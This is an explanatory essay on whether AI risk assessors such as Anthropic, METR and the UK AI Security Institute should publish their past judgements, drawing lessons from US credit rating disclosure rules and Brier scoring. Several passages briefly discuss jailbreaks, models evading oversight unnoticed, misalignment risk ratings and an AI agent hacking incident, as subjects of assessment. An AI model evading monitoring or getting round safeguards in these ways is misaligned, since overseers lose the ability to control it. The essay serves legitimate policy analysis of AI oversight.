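# Should AI risk assessors be required to publish the track record of their past judgments?

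## Who assesses AI risk, and what publishing a track record would mean

AI risk assessors judge what an AI system can do, how much harm it could cause and whether its safeguards are good enough. AI companies do much of this work on their own products. Independent evaluators, government institutes and people who write formal safety arguments do the rest. Companies use the conclusions to decide whether to release a model and under what restrictions, and outsiders often have little else to rely on.

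An assessor is any body that issues conclusions about AI risk. A judgement is a dated claim by an assessor that later evidence could support or undermine, and an outcome is the later event or finding that does so. An assessor's track record is the complete set of its past judgements, listed with their outcomes. Completeness is the demanding condition, because anybody can publish a list of the judgements they got right. US law already imposes a similar rule on credit rating agencies, which must publish statistics on how often the borrowers they rated failed to pay. AI risk assessors rarely check their old judgements in public against what happened.

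### The assessors and their documents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes two main kinds of assessment. A system card comes out with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is typical. It contains about two hundred pages of test results and a statement of how the new model changes the company's overall view of risk. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to vetted users.) A risk report comes out less often and covers all the company's models, along with its monitoring and security. The current one is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

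METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, is the best-known outside evaluator. It keeps a dated list of fifteen evaluation reports on its website, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It wrote twelve of them in partnership with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, without any company involvement. It takes no payment, though companies give it free access to their models. METR has also begun to assess companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

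The UK's AI Security Institute is a government assessor. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts how successive models since 2023 have performed on tasks such as a simplified version of self-replication, in which an AI copies itself onto other computers. Such judgements concern the direction of the whole field more than any one product.

AI developers have barely started writing safety cases, which engineers in other industries have written for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a particular use of a system is safe enough to go ahead, and lists nuclear power and aviation among the industries that rely on them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case should cover the system from development through to the period after deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*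 (2025) describes a framework, applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, under which Google reviews a safety case before deployment and may update it afterwards.

Complete published safety cases are hard to find. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) knew of none from any leading developer when they wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They called it a risk report because it describes the risk as they found it and doesn't argue that the risk met a level fixed in advance. The nearest thing to a current safety case is probably the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, which bases its conclusion on eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing).

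### Four kinds of judgement

These documents mix several sorts of claim, and different evidence counts against each.

Many of the claims are that a model lacks some capability. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot substitute for the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, a threshold it calls CB-2. OpenAI concluded that none of its GPT-5.6 models reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. A single good demonstration that the same model has the capability can refute such a claim. Nothing can fully confirm it, because the testers may have missed the right prompt or tools. Samadi (2026) points out in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that OpenAI accepts this in its own framework, which treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a later, stronger model crosses the threshold, that is not evidence against the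 claim about the earlier model.

The claim also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the newest model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what test result would have put the model over it.

Claims about safeguards can be hard to score. Anthropic wrote of Fable 5.1 that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", a jailbreak being a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. If someone found one a month later, that would count against the safeguards, but Anthropic's sentence would still be true because it describes only what the company had found by September. Whoever keeps the record has to decide whether to score the literal sentence or the assurance that readers take from it. A safeguard can also fail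 because nobody switched it on, which jailbreak testing would not reveal. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

Assessors also issue risk ratings. Anthropic, for example, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low". A catastrophe would be strong evidence against that rating, but a track record that has to wait for one is of little use. Earlier evidence can test the premises behind the rating. For example, a model might evade monitoring that the assessor had relied on, or the assessor might turn out to have overlooked a whole area of the business. As long as "low" has no number attached, even a catastrophe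 would not strictly contradict it, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

Even a forecast that a threshold will or will not be crossed by a given date may be hard to score once the date arrives. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress. If an assessor had predicted in January 2026 that no Claude model would reach that threshold within the year, people might still disagree in December about whether the prediction was right. Mowshowitz reports that METR recently estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, and he disputes Anthropic's decision that its newest model remains below the threshold.

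Risk thresholds also change. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be AI that can "significantly help" an attacker, and is now AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Forecasts about the old and new thresholds concern different events, even if both thresholds have the same name, so a redefinition like this can split a track record into two parts that aren't directly comparable.

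### Three ways to publish a record

The least demanding form of disclosure is a public archive of every judgement, with its date and original wording. METR's list of evaluations comes close to this. The assessor does not admit errors or calculate a score, and readers have to look up the outcomes themselves.

A risk label alone makes a poor archive entry. Samadi uses the example of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI rated "medium" risk for persuasion. The model's voice output had scored low, and its text output had only just crossed the threshold for medium. Anyone checking the rating later would need to know that. Samadi's list of what should stay visible would serve as a template for an archive entry: what the assessor tested, what it compared the result with, the rule for the threshold, which safeguards were active, how hard the simulated attackers tried, and what remained uncertain.

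In a retrospective review, the assessor revisits an earlier judgement and explains how well it held up and why. Anthropic did this in August 2026. After discovering the gap in its filters, the company decided that the risk from its models in February had been low, not very low as it said at the time, The Next Web reports. OpenAI has done something related. It tested after the fact whether its production safeguards would have prevented a hacking incident involving its agents and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and it believes they would have. Although Anthropic's review was unflattering to the company, both companies chose which judgement to revisit, so readers cannot tell how many others they left alone.

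Summary statistics deal with that by counting every judgement. They show how often the claims that an assessor made with a given confidence turned out to be true. The credit agencies publish their record in this form, the only one of the three that lets a reader compare assessors at a glance. The results also depend on many decisions that the reader never sees, about what counts as one judgement and what counts as a failure.

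In the auditing literature, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators disclose their background, including their "track record of conducting evaluations". Even this is rare, since only three of the twenty evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 reviewed for the paper gave any such background. The proposal is weaker than a requirement to publish past judgments because it would show an evaluator's experience but not their accuracy. An evaluator could list fifteen past evaluations without showing how many had held up.

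Laboratories are the obvious targets for a legal duty to publish, since they judge their own products and profit from a favourable verdict. The same rule would cover authors of safety cases who work for a laboratory. The duty would be harder to apply to outside evaluators, because they do not always control what they publish. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's latest review of its risk report, although it redacted nothing. A law requiring METR to publish every judgement would have to override terms like these or make an exception for them. If the duty covered a government institute, the state would be imposing it on itself.

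The likely readers of a published track record are the people who already read system cards, among whom Samadi lists regulators, researchers, journalists, business customers and the companies' own safety committees. A regulator deciding which evaluators to trust needs figures it can compare, while a researcher would rather have the archive. Comparable figures may be limited for now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, which leaves less to count.

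### Calibration and the Brier score

If an assessor states its judgements as probabilities, we can score them using standard methods. One measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an assessor is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance come true.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures the error claim by claim. Write down the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the claims:

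Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

Suppose an assessor gives each of ten safeguards a 5% chance of being broken within six months, and attackers break one in that time. The nine that held each add 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total squared error, or 0.0225 together. The one that broke adds 0.95² = 0.9025. Dividing the total of 0.925 by ten gives a Brier score of 0.0925.

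Whether a score of 0.0925 is good depends on the alternatives. An assessor who said 50% every time, giving no view either way, would score 0.25. One who said 10% every time would have matched the observed frequency exactly and scored 0.09, hardly better than 0.0925. One who was certain that nothing would break would score 0.1. So when the events are rare, the score barely separates a careful assessor from a reckless one. An assessor can do much better by knowing which safeguard is weak. The one who said 10% throughout was perfectly calibrated but could not have told anyone which safeguard to fix, while one who gave 80% to the safeguard that broke and 2% to each of the others would score about 0.004.

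This arithmetic requires numerical probabilities. In its August report, Anthropic describes various dangers as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", so the formula can't be applied until somebody assigns a value of p to each phrase.

### Sound judgements and lucky ones

An assessor can score well without good judgement, as Anthropic's filter gap illustrates. When the company wrote its February report, it had not considered its contractor platforms as a source of risk. Its staff later reviewed the suspicious conversations from those months and found no clearly concerning misuse, The Next Web reports. Anyone who judged the February report only by whether harm occurred would have to pass it, even though its reasoning was faulty and did nothing to bring about the good outcome.

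A short track record can also make a good assessor look bad. If the assessor of the ten safeguards was right to give each a 5% chance of being broken, there would still be a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one break. A journalist could then report that a safeguard experts had called 95% secure had failed, even though the assessor had made no mistake. This kind of luck averages out over hundreds of comparable judgements, but AI assessors have made far fewer.

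Reviewers can, however, examine the reasoning without waiting for the outcome. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that two teams reviewing Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, one inside the company and one at METR, both accepted its risk rating but doubted parts of the supporting argument and evidence. Years without a disaster would vindicate the rating without resolving those doubts. Readers need the original argument to tell whether an assessor was right for the right reasons, and a table of hits and misses does not include it.

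## The US rules that make credit rating agencies publish their default statistics

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Agencies express it as a letter grade, with AAA for the safest borrowers. The three dominant agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. They rate companies, governments and individual securities, such as bonds backed by thousands of home loans. The issuer of the debt usually pays for the rating. Issuer-paid ratings made up more than 98% of the total, according to *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Most of the rest came from agencies that sell subscriptions to investors.

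In 2007 and 2008, as US house prices fell and homeowners stopped paying their mortgages, large numbers of top-rated mortgage securities collapsed. Agencies had rated them using models that relied on loan data, such as the borrower's income and the value of the house. The firm arranging the deal supplied this data, and errors in it could make the model's prediction badly wrong. The SEC's 2009 rules made agencies disclose whether anyone had verified the data, whether they assessed the quality of the lenders, and whether they revisited old ratings after improving their models.

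### From the 2006 Act to the 2014 rules

Congress had begun to regulate the agencies before the crash. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of September 2006 set up a public register of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. The status was valuable because other rules relied on it. For example, the capital a bank had to hold depended partly on the ratings of its investments. SEC staff had previously granted the status by letter, a process that critics found opaque. Under the Act, codified in *15 USC 78o7*, an agency that applies to register must supply statistics on its performance over short, medium and long periods. Agencies that don't register are exempt from this requirement.

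The Act did not say which statistics agencies had to publish. When the SEC (2007) wrote the first rules, it asked whether every agency should calculate them in the same way. Three commenters were in favour, because it would make agencies easier to compare. Others objected that agencies used different rating methods and different definitions of default, and that a standard measure might interfere with how they rated. The SEC said it was "not prepared to prescribe standard metrics at this time". Each agency had to publish its default and downgrade rates and explain how it had calculated them, but it could choose the method, which turned out to be the main weakness of the early rules.

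The SEC tightened the rules twice in 2009. In February it required separate figures for each class of rating, so that an agency could no longer blend its mortgage ratings with its ratings of companies. It also fixed the periods the figures cover at one, three and ten years; previously, agencies had decided what "short-term" meant. It replaced "downgrade" rates with "transition" rates, which count upgrades as well. Both sets of amendments also required agencies to publish the histories of individual ratings.

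Rating agencies could still choose how to calculate their statistics. In September 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the published data were of limited use. The SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014) explains that the main difficulty was that agencies used different methods. Some used a "single cohort", reporting, for example, what had become by December 31, 2009 of the ratings in force on December 31, 2006. Others published an average over many three-year periods, perhaps going back to 1981.

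After a crisis, the two methods can produce very different default rates. If 1% of an agency's ratings default in each of nine periods and 21% default in the tenth, the single-cohort figure for the latest period is 21% and the average over all ten is 3%. The GAO accepted both methods as valid but found that they "do not yield comparable information".

Congress had already passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis, in July 2010. The Act required the SEC to make agencies publish information that would let users judge the accuracy of ratings and compare agencies. The disclosures had to be clear to investors with little expertise, cover a range of years, include ratings the agency had withdrawn, and be free on the agency's website.

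The SEC proposed rules in May 2011 and adopted them in August 2014, four years after the Act. The rules require every agency to use the single-cohort method. The SEC chose it because it is simpler to calculate, easier for an unsophisticated investor to follow, and more likely to show how ratings performed in the latest economic cycle. One commenter wanted agencies to publish both sets of figures, but the SEC thought this would make the document too long and complicated. Some agencies had been adding a lot of other material about their performance, so the SEC also banned all other statistics from the document. An agency that prefers its averages can say so briefly and link to them.

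The SEC can tell an agency how to report its failures, but US law forbids it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC hoped that publication would make agencies more accountable and help smaller ones prove themselves. Researchers have since studied whether ratings became more accurate. Past performance can also affect an agency's registration. When the SEC considers removing an agency from the register for one class of rating because the agency lacks adequate resources, the law requires the SEC to consider whether the agency's ratings in that class have been inaccurate over a sustained period.

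### How an agency fills in the tables

The instructions are in the SEC's *Application for Registration as a Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO)*, usually called Form NRSRO. Exhibit 1 of the form contains the performance statistics. It has one set of tables for banks and brokers, one for insurers, one for other companies, seven for securities backed by loans and similar assets, and three for government debt. Each set has a one-year, a three-year and a ten-year table, so an agency that rates all of these has to publish 39 tables.

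Each table is a transition matrix, which shows where the ratings in each grade ended up. The agency starts with all the ratings in force on a date one, three or ten years before the latest December 31. It leaves out preliminary ratings and borrowers already in default. The group is then fixed, so the agency can't drop a rating because of what happened next. A rule for AI assessors would similarly need to fix the list of judgements before anybody knows how they turned out.

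Agencies count each company once, however many bonds it has issued. If an agency rates a company AA, its main bonds AA and its riskier bonds BBB, only the company's own rating enters the group. The SEC first proposed counting all of these ratings, but changed the rule after agencies pointed out that this could count the same borrower several times. Agencies count securities backed by pools of loans individually, because these securities have no borrower in the usual sense.

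Here is one row of an invented table for an agency with only three grades:

| Rating at start | Number of ratings | A | B | C | Default | Paid off | Withdrawn (other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70% | 4% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 20% |

Of the 100 borrowers rated A at the start, 70 were still at A on the end date, four had moved to B and one to C. The rating columns count only the rating on the end date, so a borrower that fell to C and climbed back to A counts as unchanged. The last three columns record events at any point in the period. Each row must add up to 100%, so every borrower has to be counted in one of the columns.

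A rating is counted under "Default" if the borrower missed a payment of interest or principal, if the security's principal was written down, or if the agency declared a default under its own definition. The agency's definition can therefore add defaults to the count but can't remove any. The default stays in the table even if the borrower recovers and the agency gives it a new rating. "Paid off" means that the borrower repaid the debt in full and the agency withdrew the rating for that reason. Any other withdrawal goes in the final column, even if the agency later rates the borrower again.

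Agencies must update the tables within 90 days of the end of each calendar year and post them on their websites for free within ten business days of filing. An intentional misstatement or omission can be a federal crime.

### A row from a real filing

Egan-Jones' *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) is an example of these published statistics. Egan-Jones is one of the smaller US agencies. The first table follows 638 ratings of banks, brokers and other financial institutions from the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, on a 21-step scale from AAA down to C.

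At the start, 139 of these ratings stood at A. A year later, 117 (84.2%) were still there, nine (6.5%) had moved to a lower rating, and Egan-Jones had withdrawn 11 (7.9%). The remaining two ratings make up 0.7% each, so one more downgrade would change the figures by less than a percentage point.

The BB row contains three ratings. Its entries of 33.4%, 33.3% and 33.3% show only that three borrowers had three different outcomes. The AAA row has one rating, the AA+ row has two, and five of the 21 rows are empty. The ten-year table has even less data, with 113 ratings in total and 19 at A.

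DBRS, another agency, had warned the SEC that the single-cohort method would produce erratic figures for agencies with few ratings and so put them at a disadvantage. It also wanted three categories of asset-backed securities instead of seven, because finer divisions would leave many tables almost empty. The SEC kept its seven categories and its method, and relied on the column that gives the number of ratings. That column lets readers distinguish a 50% default rate based on ten ratings from one based on 5,000.

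This is a reasonable answer for credit ratings, where the larger groups contain hundreds or thousands of borrowers. It would help much less for AI, because METR's fifteen evaluation reports would be a small group even if they all covered the same question about similar models.

The tables also can't show whether a grade's default rate is too high, because the grades aren't tied to specific rates. Egan-Jones, for example, defines an A rating as a high level of creditworthiness with low sensitivity to changing credit conditions. Without a stated probability, readers can't calculate a Brier score. They can check whether borrowers with lower grades default more often than those with higher ones, and whether one agency's A borrowers default more often than another's. Standard & Poor's told the SEC that measures of how well an agency ranks borrowers, such as the Gini coefficient, suit this kind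 of scale better. The same kind of test would work for Anthropic's "low" and "very low" risk ratings only if there were many rated risks to compare.

### Why withdrawn ratings matter

In the invented row, two of the 100 borrowers defaulted and the agency withdrew 20 ratings. The default rate is 2% if we divide by all 100 borrowers, or 2.5% if we leave out the withdrawn ratings and divide by 80. The SEC's instructions require the first calculation, which gives the lower rate. They also require the agency to show the withdrawals, so readers can calculate the second rate.

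Neither figure includes what happened to the 20 borrowers after the agency stopped rating them. The true default rate for the original group was 2% if none of them defaulted within the period, 7% if five did, and 22% if all of them did. An agency may withdraw a rating for innocent reasons, such as a merger or a borrower no longer wanting to pay for it. But an agency that expected a borrower to default could also withdraw the rating early to keep the default out of its statistics.

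In 2008 the SEC proposed that agencies count defaults that occurred after they had withdrawn a rating, explicitly to stop them from manipulating the figures. The agencies replied that they would have to watch former clients indefinitely, often without the information they needed. The SEC accepted this and dropped the idea in February 2009. Instead it required agencies to report the number of rating actions, including withdrawals, to it each year, so that its staff could look into an unusually large number.

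The current instructions close part of the gap by counting a rating as a default even if the agency withdraws it on or after the day of the default. If the agency withdraws the rating earlier, the instructions do not expressly require it to keep tracking the borrower.

Withdrawals can leave a large gap in the record. In Egan-Jones's three-year table for financial institutions, 29.1% of the ratings that started at A had been withdrawn by the end, compared with 7.9% in the one-year table. In its ten-year table for companies, the agency withdrew 27.1% of the 104 ratings at A and 54.9% of the 60 at B+, a much riskier grade. Outcomes were therefore missing more often where default was more likely. An AI assessor's record would have a similar gap whenever a developer retired a model and everybody stopped testing it.

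### Rating histories

A matrix describes a group of borrowers without naming them. To see how an agency rated a particular borrower, a reader needs the borrower's rating history, a dated list of every rating the agency gave it. According to the SEC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide*, the history must include upgrades, downgrades, affirmations and withdrawals. With enough histories, an outsider can calculate default rates without relying on the agency's own tables.

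The SEC originally wanted agencies to publish all their rating histories after six months. Agencies objected that they sold this data. Some argued that forcing them to give it away would be taking private property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. Agencies funded by subscriptions said the rule might put them out of business.

In February 2009 the SEC settled for requiring agencies to publish the histories of a random 10% of their issuer-paid ratings, with a six-month delay, in any class where they had at least 500 such ratings. When ratings dropped out of the sample, agencies had to pick the replacements at random, because otherwise they could have chosen ratings that had proved accurate.

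In its November amendments, the SEC (2009) added to the sample requirement by extending the duty to every rating first issued on or after June 26, 2007, whoever had paid for it. Agencies must publish the data in a machine-readable format. In return, they got longer to publish each change, 12 months for issuer-paid ratings and 24 months for all others. The delays protected their subscription business, since investors pay for current ratings and have less use for old ones.

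The starting date of June 2007 excluded many of the failed mortgage ratings, which agencies had issued earlier. The 2014 rules extended the duty to older ratings that were still in force and kept the delays of 12 and 24 months. A delay for AI assessments would serve a different purpose, such as giving a company time to fix a weakness before the public learns of it.

### The look-back review

Dodd-Frank also requires agencies to review some past ratings for conflicts of interest rather than accuracy. When an analyst leaves to work for a company they helped rate, the agency must check whether the prospect of the new job influenced the rating. The review covers analysts who worked on that company's ratings in the year before a rating action.

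If a rating agency finds that a conflict of interest influenced a rating, the 2014 rules require it to decide promptly whether the current rating should change. It must then publish either a new rating or a confirmation of the old one, and in either case disclose the nature of the conflict and how it affected the earlier rating. The SEC first wanted an estimate of the size of the effect, but Moody's called this "practically impossible", and the final rule requires a description instead.

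The SEC gives an example in which an analyst raises a borrower's rating from BBB to AA and then leaves to work for the borrower. The agency finds that the upgrade was unjustified and that the analyst was hoping for the job. But the borrower has since reported good results, and the agency reaches AA again in a new analysis. It can keep the rating, which would look like a success in the transition matrix, but it must disclose what happened.

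All the agencies had written procedures for these reviews by 2013, but SEC inspectors found that two larger and six smaller agencies did not consistently search well enough for such cases or lacked adequate policies for doing so.

### The European Union's central repository

In the United States each agency calculates and publishes its own statistics, whereas in the European Union the regulator does this. Under the EU's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies, registered agencies send their rating data to CEREP, a central repository run by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). ESMA produces the default and transition statistics and publishes them on one website, where the public can look up any agency.

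Because one body does the calculations in the EU system, agencies have less room to interpret the instructions in their own favour. The system is also more convenient for readers than the US one. In the US, agencies file their tables with the SEC as PDFs, so anyone who wants to compare ten agencies has to copy the figures from ten documents or rebuild the statistics from the rating histories. The EU system does need a regulator with the staff and data to run it. For AI, it would also be unclear who should keep the record, since a government institute that tests models would have its own judgements on the list.

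## Whether those rules made credit ratings more accurate

If compulsory publication had worked as Congress intended, ratings would have become better predictors of default. Investors would have used the statistics, business would have moved to the agencies with the best records, and new agencies could have won clients by pointing to their results. Some new agencies have grown, but the rest of the evidence is weak or discouraging. The effect of publication is also hard to isolate, because it was introduced alongside new legal liability, rules on conflicts of interest and closer supervision.

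### Whether investors could use the figures

In 2010 GAO staff tried to compare the agencies using their published figures, as the SEC expected investors to do. They failed, and the mismatch between single-cohort and average figures was only one of the reasons. One agency left defaults out of its transition rates. Another grouped companies by the first rating it had ever given them, going back to 1983, so a company rated AAA in the 1980s and downgraded well before it defaulted in 2009 still counted as a AAA default. Four agencies published percentages without the number of ratings behind them.

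The rating histories were no better, because GAO could not calculate reliable statistics from the 10% samples of any of the seven agencies it examined. No agency had published a guide to its data, so GAO staff had to contact several of them to find out what the columns meant. One agency's file contained no defaults because the agency did not regard default as a rating. The fuller histories, which covered ratings first issued since June 2007, were missing some company ratings. GAO staff could not find those of Ford, General Electric or Allstate in one agency's file, although the agency was rating all three at the time.

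GAO also reported that, according to one agency, about 20% of the defaults it had recorded for companies, financial institutions and insurers happened after it withdrew the rating. An agency that stopped tracking issuers after withdrawing their ratings would have missed all of these defaults.

The 2014 rules dealt with several of these faults, but they could not make different agencies' ratings mean the same thing. Some agencies rate only the chance of default, while others also consider how much investors would lose. Some try to discount the current state of the economy, while others update their ratings as conditions change. One agency can therefore look steadier than another in a table just because the two are measuring different things.

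There is less evidence on whether investors looked at the statistics. The boards of money market funds, which invest in very safe short-term debt, briefly had a strong reason to. In February 2010 the SEC told them to name at least four agencies each year whose ratings they considered reliable, which they could hardly do conscientiously without checking how the agencies had performed. But five months later, the Dodd-Frank Act ordered the SEC to remove ratings from its rules.

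### Corporate ratings after Dodd-Frank

Pressure on a rating agency may make its analysts more careful, which economists call the disciplining hypothesis. Under the reputation hypothesis, an agency worried about its reputation may instead lower its ratings whatever its analysts believe. It has reason to do so because investors sue when a highly rated company defaults, but not when a low-rated company keeps paying its debts.

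Dimitrov, Palia and Tang tested both explanations in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015). They collected 26,625 rating announcements by Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch on US corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012, excluding financial companies. They then compared the announcements made before the Act passed in July 2010 with those made after.

Among companies in similar financial health, the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade (BB+ or lower) were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before. False warnings, which the study defines as ratings of BB+ or lower on bonds that do not default within a year, also became more common. Their odds were 1.84 times as high as before, and their probability rose by about 14 percentage points.

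Markets also reacted less to downgrades. On average, a downgrade reduced a bond's price by 1.02% before the Act and by 0.65% afterwards. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%, although the statistical evidence for that change is weaker. Bond prices reacted to upgrades about as much as before.

The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had few clients. Moody's and S&P earned more from their dominance there and so had more to lose from a damaged reputation. In the quarter of industries where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold. This pattern is the best support for the reputation hypothesis, because a general change in the economy would not obviously produce it.

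However, the result depends heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw data, average ratings rose after the Act and false warnings fell from 45% of announcements to 39%, because companies were recovering from the recession. The deterioration appears only after adjusting for borrowers' improved financial health. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they added controls for economic growth and stock market performance, which makes it less likely that the recession alone explains the deterioration.

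The study's measure of false warnings is also harsh. It counts a rating of BB+ or lower as a false warning if the borrower doesn't default within a year, but a BB+ rating doesn't predict that it will. Very few bonds in the sample defaulted that soon, so counting false warnings is close to counting low ratings, and this finding adds less to the first one than it seems to. The study found the same result with a two-year window and with a lower cut-off of B+, but defaults are still uncommon with either change. The market reaction is more independent evidence, but agencies were changing ratings by fewer notches at a time after the Act (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+), which could explain part of the difference between the simple averages.

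Evidence from Europe points in a similar direction. Jones, Alsakka and colleagues compared ratings of financial institutions before and after the EU's reforms. Rating inflation fell, which was one of the reforms' aims, but unwarranted downgrades and false warnings increased. The researchers conclude that agencies had become more conservative and had not improved the quality of their ratings.

*The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018), by contrast, finds that S&P's ratings of US state governments were higher and more stable after the Act, with fewer downgrades and more upgrades. States also paid less to borrow. The paper presents these results as support for the disciplining hypothesis. They do rule out a general lowering of ratings, but higher and more stable ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. US states default so rarely that default data could hardly show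 whether accuracy improved.

Ratings seem to have improved after an earlier reform, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Dimitrov and colleagues cite Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), who found that agencies downgraded sooner and rated more accurately after the Act. Regulatory pressure therefore doesn't always make ratings worse.

Excessive caution harms borrowers. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) compared low-rated companies with similar unrated companies. After Dodd-Frank, the low-rated companies, for which another downgrade would have been expensive, reduced their borrowing and investment.

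### Separating disclosure from liability

None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing past performance. Dodd-Frank sharply increased rating agencies' exposure to liability as soon as it passed in July 2010. It made it easier for the SEC to bring claims and for investors to sue, since investors now had to show only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to carry out a reasonable investigation. The uniform performance tables didn't come until 2014, and the data used by Dimitrov and colleagues end in 2012. For most of the period studied, both before and after July 2010, agencies were still publishing their old statistics, which couldn't be compared across agencies.

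The effect of publication is also hard to isolate in Europe, because the EU's reforms combined central publication of default statistics with registration and supervision. Jones and colleagues attribute the change in behaviour to increased scrutiny by regulators.

Disclosure might even have the opposite effect from liability. Lawsuits punish ratings that were too high, but a table of default rates can also expose ratings that were too low. If an agency rates everyone too low, its lower grades fill up with borrowers who keep paying, and the default rates for those grades look oddly low. This would restrain an overcautious agency only if people read the figures for the lower grades, and the research on Dodd-Frank does not test this effect.

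To isolate the effect of disclosure, a researcher would need to compare agencies that had to publish with similar agencies that did not. The SEC's 2009 sample rule roughly created these two groups by setting a threshold of 500 issuer-paid ratings. But only ten agencies were registered, so few would be near that threshold, and GAO could not use the samples they published under the rule.

Dodd-Frank made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in the official documents for a new security. This was meant to make the ratings more reliable, but the agencies responded by refusing to let anyone quote them, which left investors with less information. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the requirement for those products. The requirement stayed in force for corporate bonds, and their documents continued to omit the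 ratings.

### How S&P lost a market and won part of it back

The case for publishing a track record assumes that an agency with a bad reputation loses business. S&P's experience in 2011 was an unusually clear test of that assumption.

This market was for commercial mortgage securities, which are bonds backed by loans on property such as offices, shops and hotels. One type, called a "fusion" deal, mixes a few large loans with many small ones. In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments. The SEC later alleged that S&P used the new method for its ratings but kept giving investors figures from the old one in its reports.

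In July 2011, after investors asked about the method, S&P announced that it had found conflicting calculations. It then withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close, delaying it for weeks. Issuers stopped hiring S&P to rate fusion deals for more than a year. S&P returned in September 2012 with new rating criteria, which some market participants considered lenient.

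Baghai and Becker (2020), *Reputations and credit ratings*, used this episode to study what an agency does after losing its reputation. They could compare S&P's ratings with those of Moody's and Fitch on the same commercial mortgage securities, because several agencies usually rate each one. The detailed figures here come from a 2016 working paper version, *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, which covers 153 fusion deals and 3,678 ratings between 2008 and 2014.

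Before July 2011, S&P had not disagreed with the other two on any part of any fusion deal in the data. After its return, its ratings averaged about a tenth of a notch higher than theirs. The gap was a fifth to a quarter of a notch without the safest parts of each deal, which everyone rated AAA. S&P was more generous only on larger deals and on deals from the biggest issuers. Its ratings of other commercial mortgage securities showed no such change, so a general shift in its view of the property market probably doesn't explain the gap.

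S&P recovered some of its business. Its market share relative to its two rivals was on average 51 percentage points lower after July 2011 than before, but the shortfall was about 28 points smaller under the new criteria than during the freeze. Baghai and Becker cannot prove that higher ratings caused the recovery, since S&P may also have changed its prices. They also acknowledge that a tenth of a notch is a modest distortion. They compared S&P's ratings with those of other agencies, not with later defaults, so their study shows that S&P became more lenient but does not establish that its ratings became less accurate.

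Even so, this case fits poorly with the view that reputation keeps agencies accurate. The market punished S&P quickly and severely, but it did so over an inconsistency and a disrupted deal, before any default could show whether the ratings were wrong. S&P then regained clients while rating more generously than its competitors. The law required it to publish performance statistics throughout. The other serious penalty came from the SEC, whose charges S&P settled in 2015 by paying about $58 million and accepting a one-year ban on rating fusion deals.

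### What happens when the issuer chooses the agency

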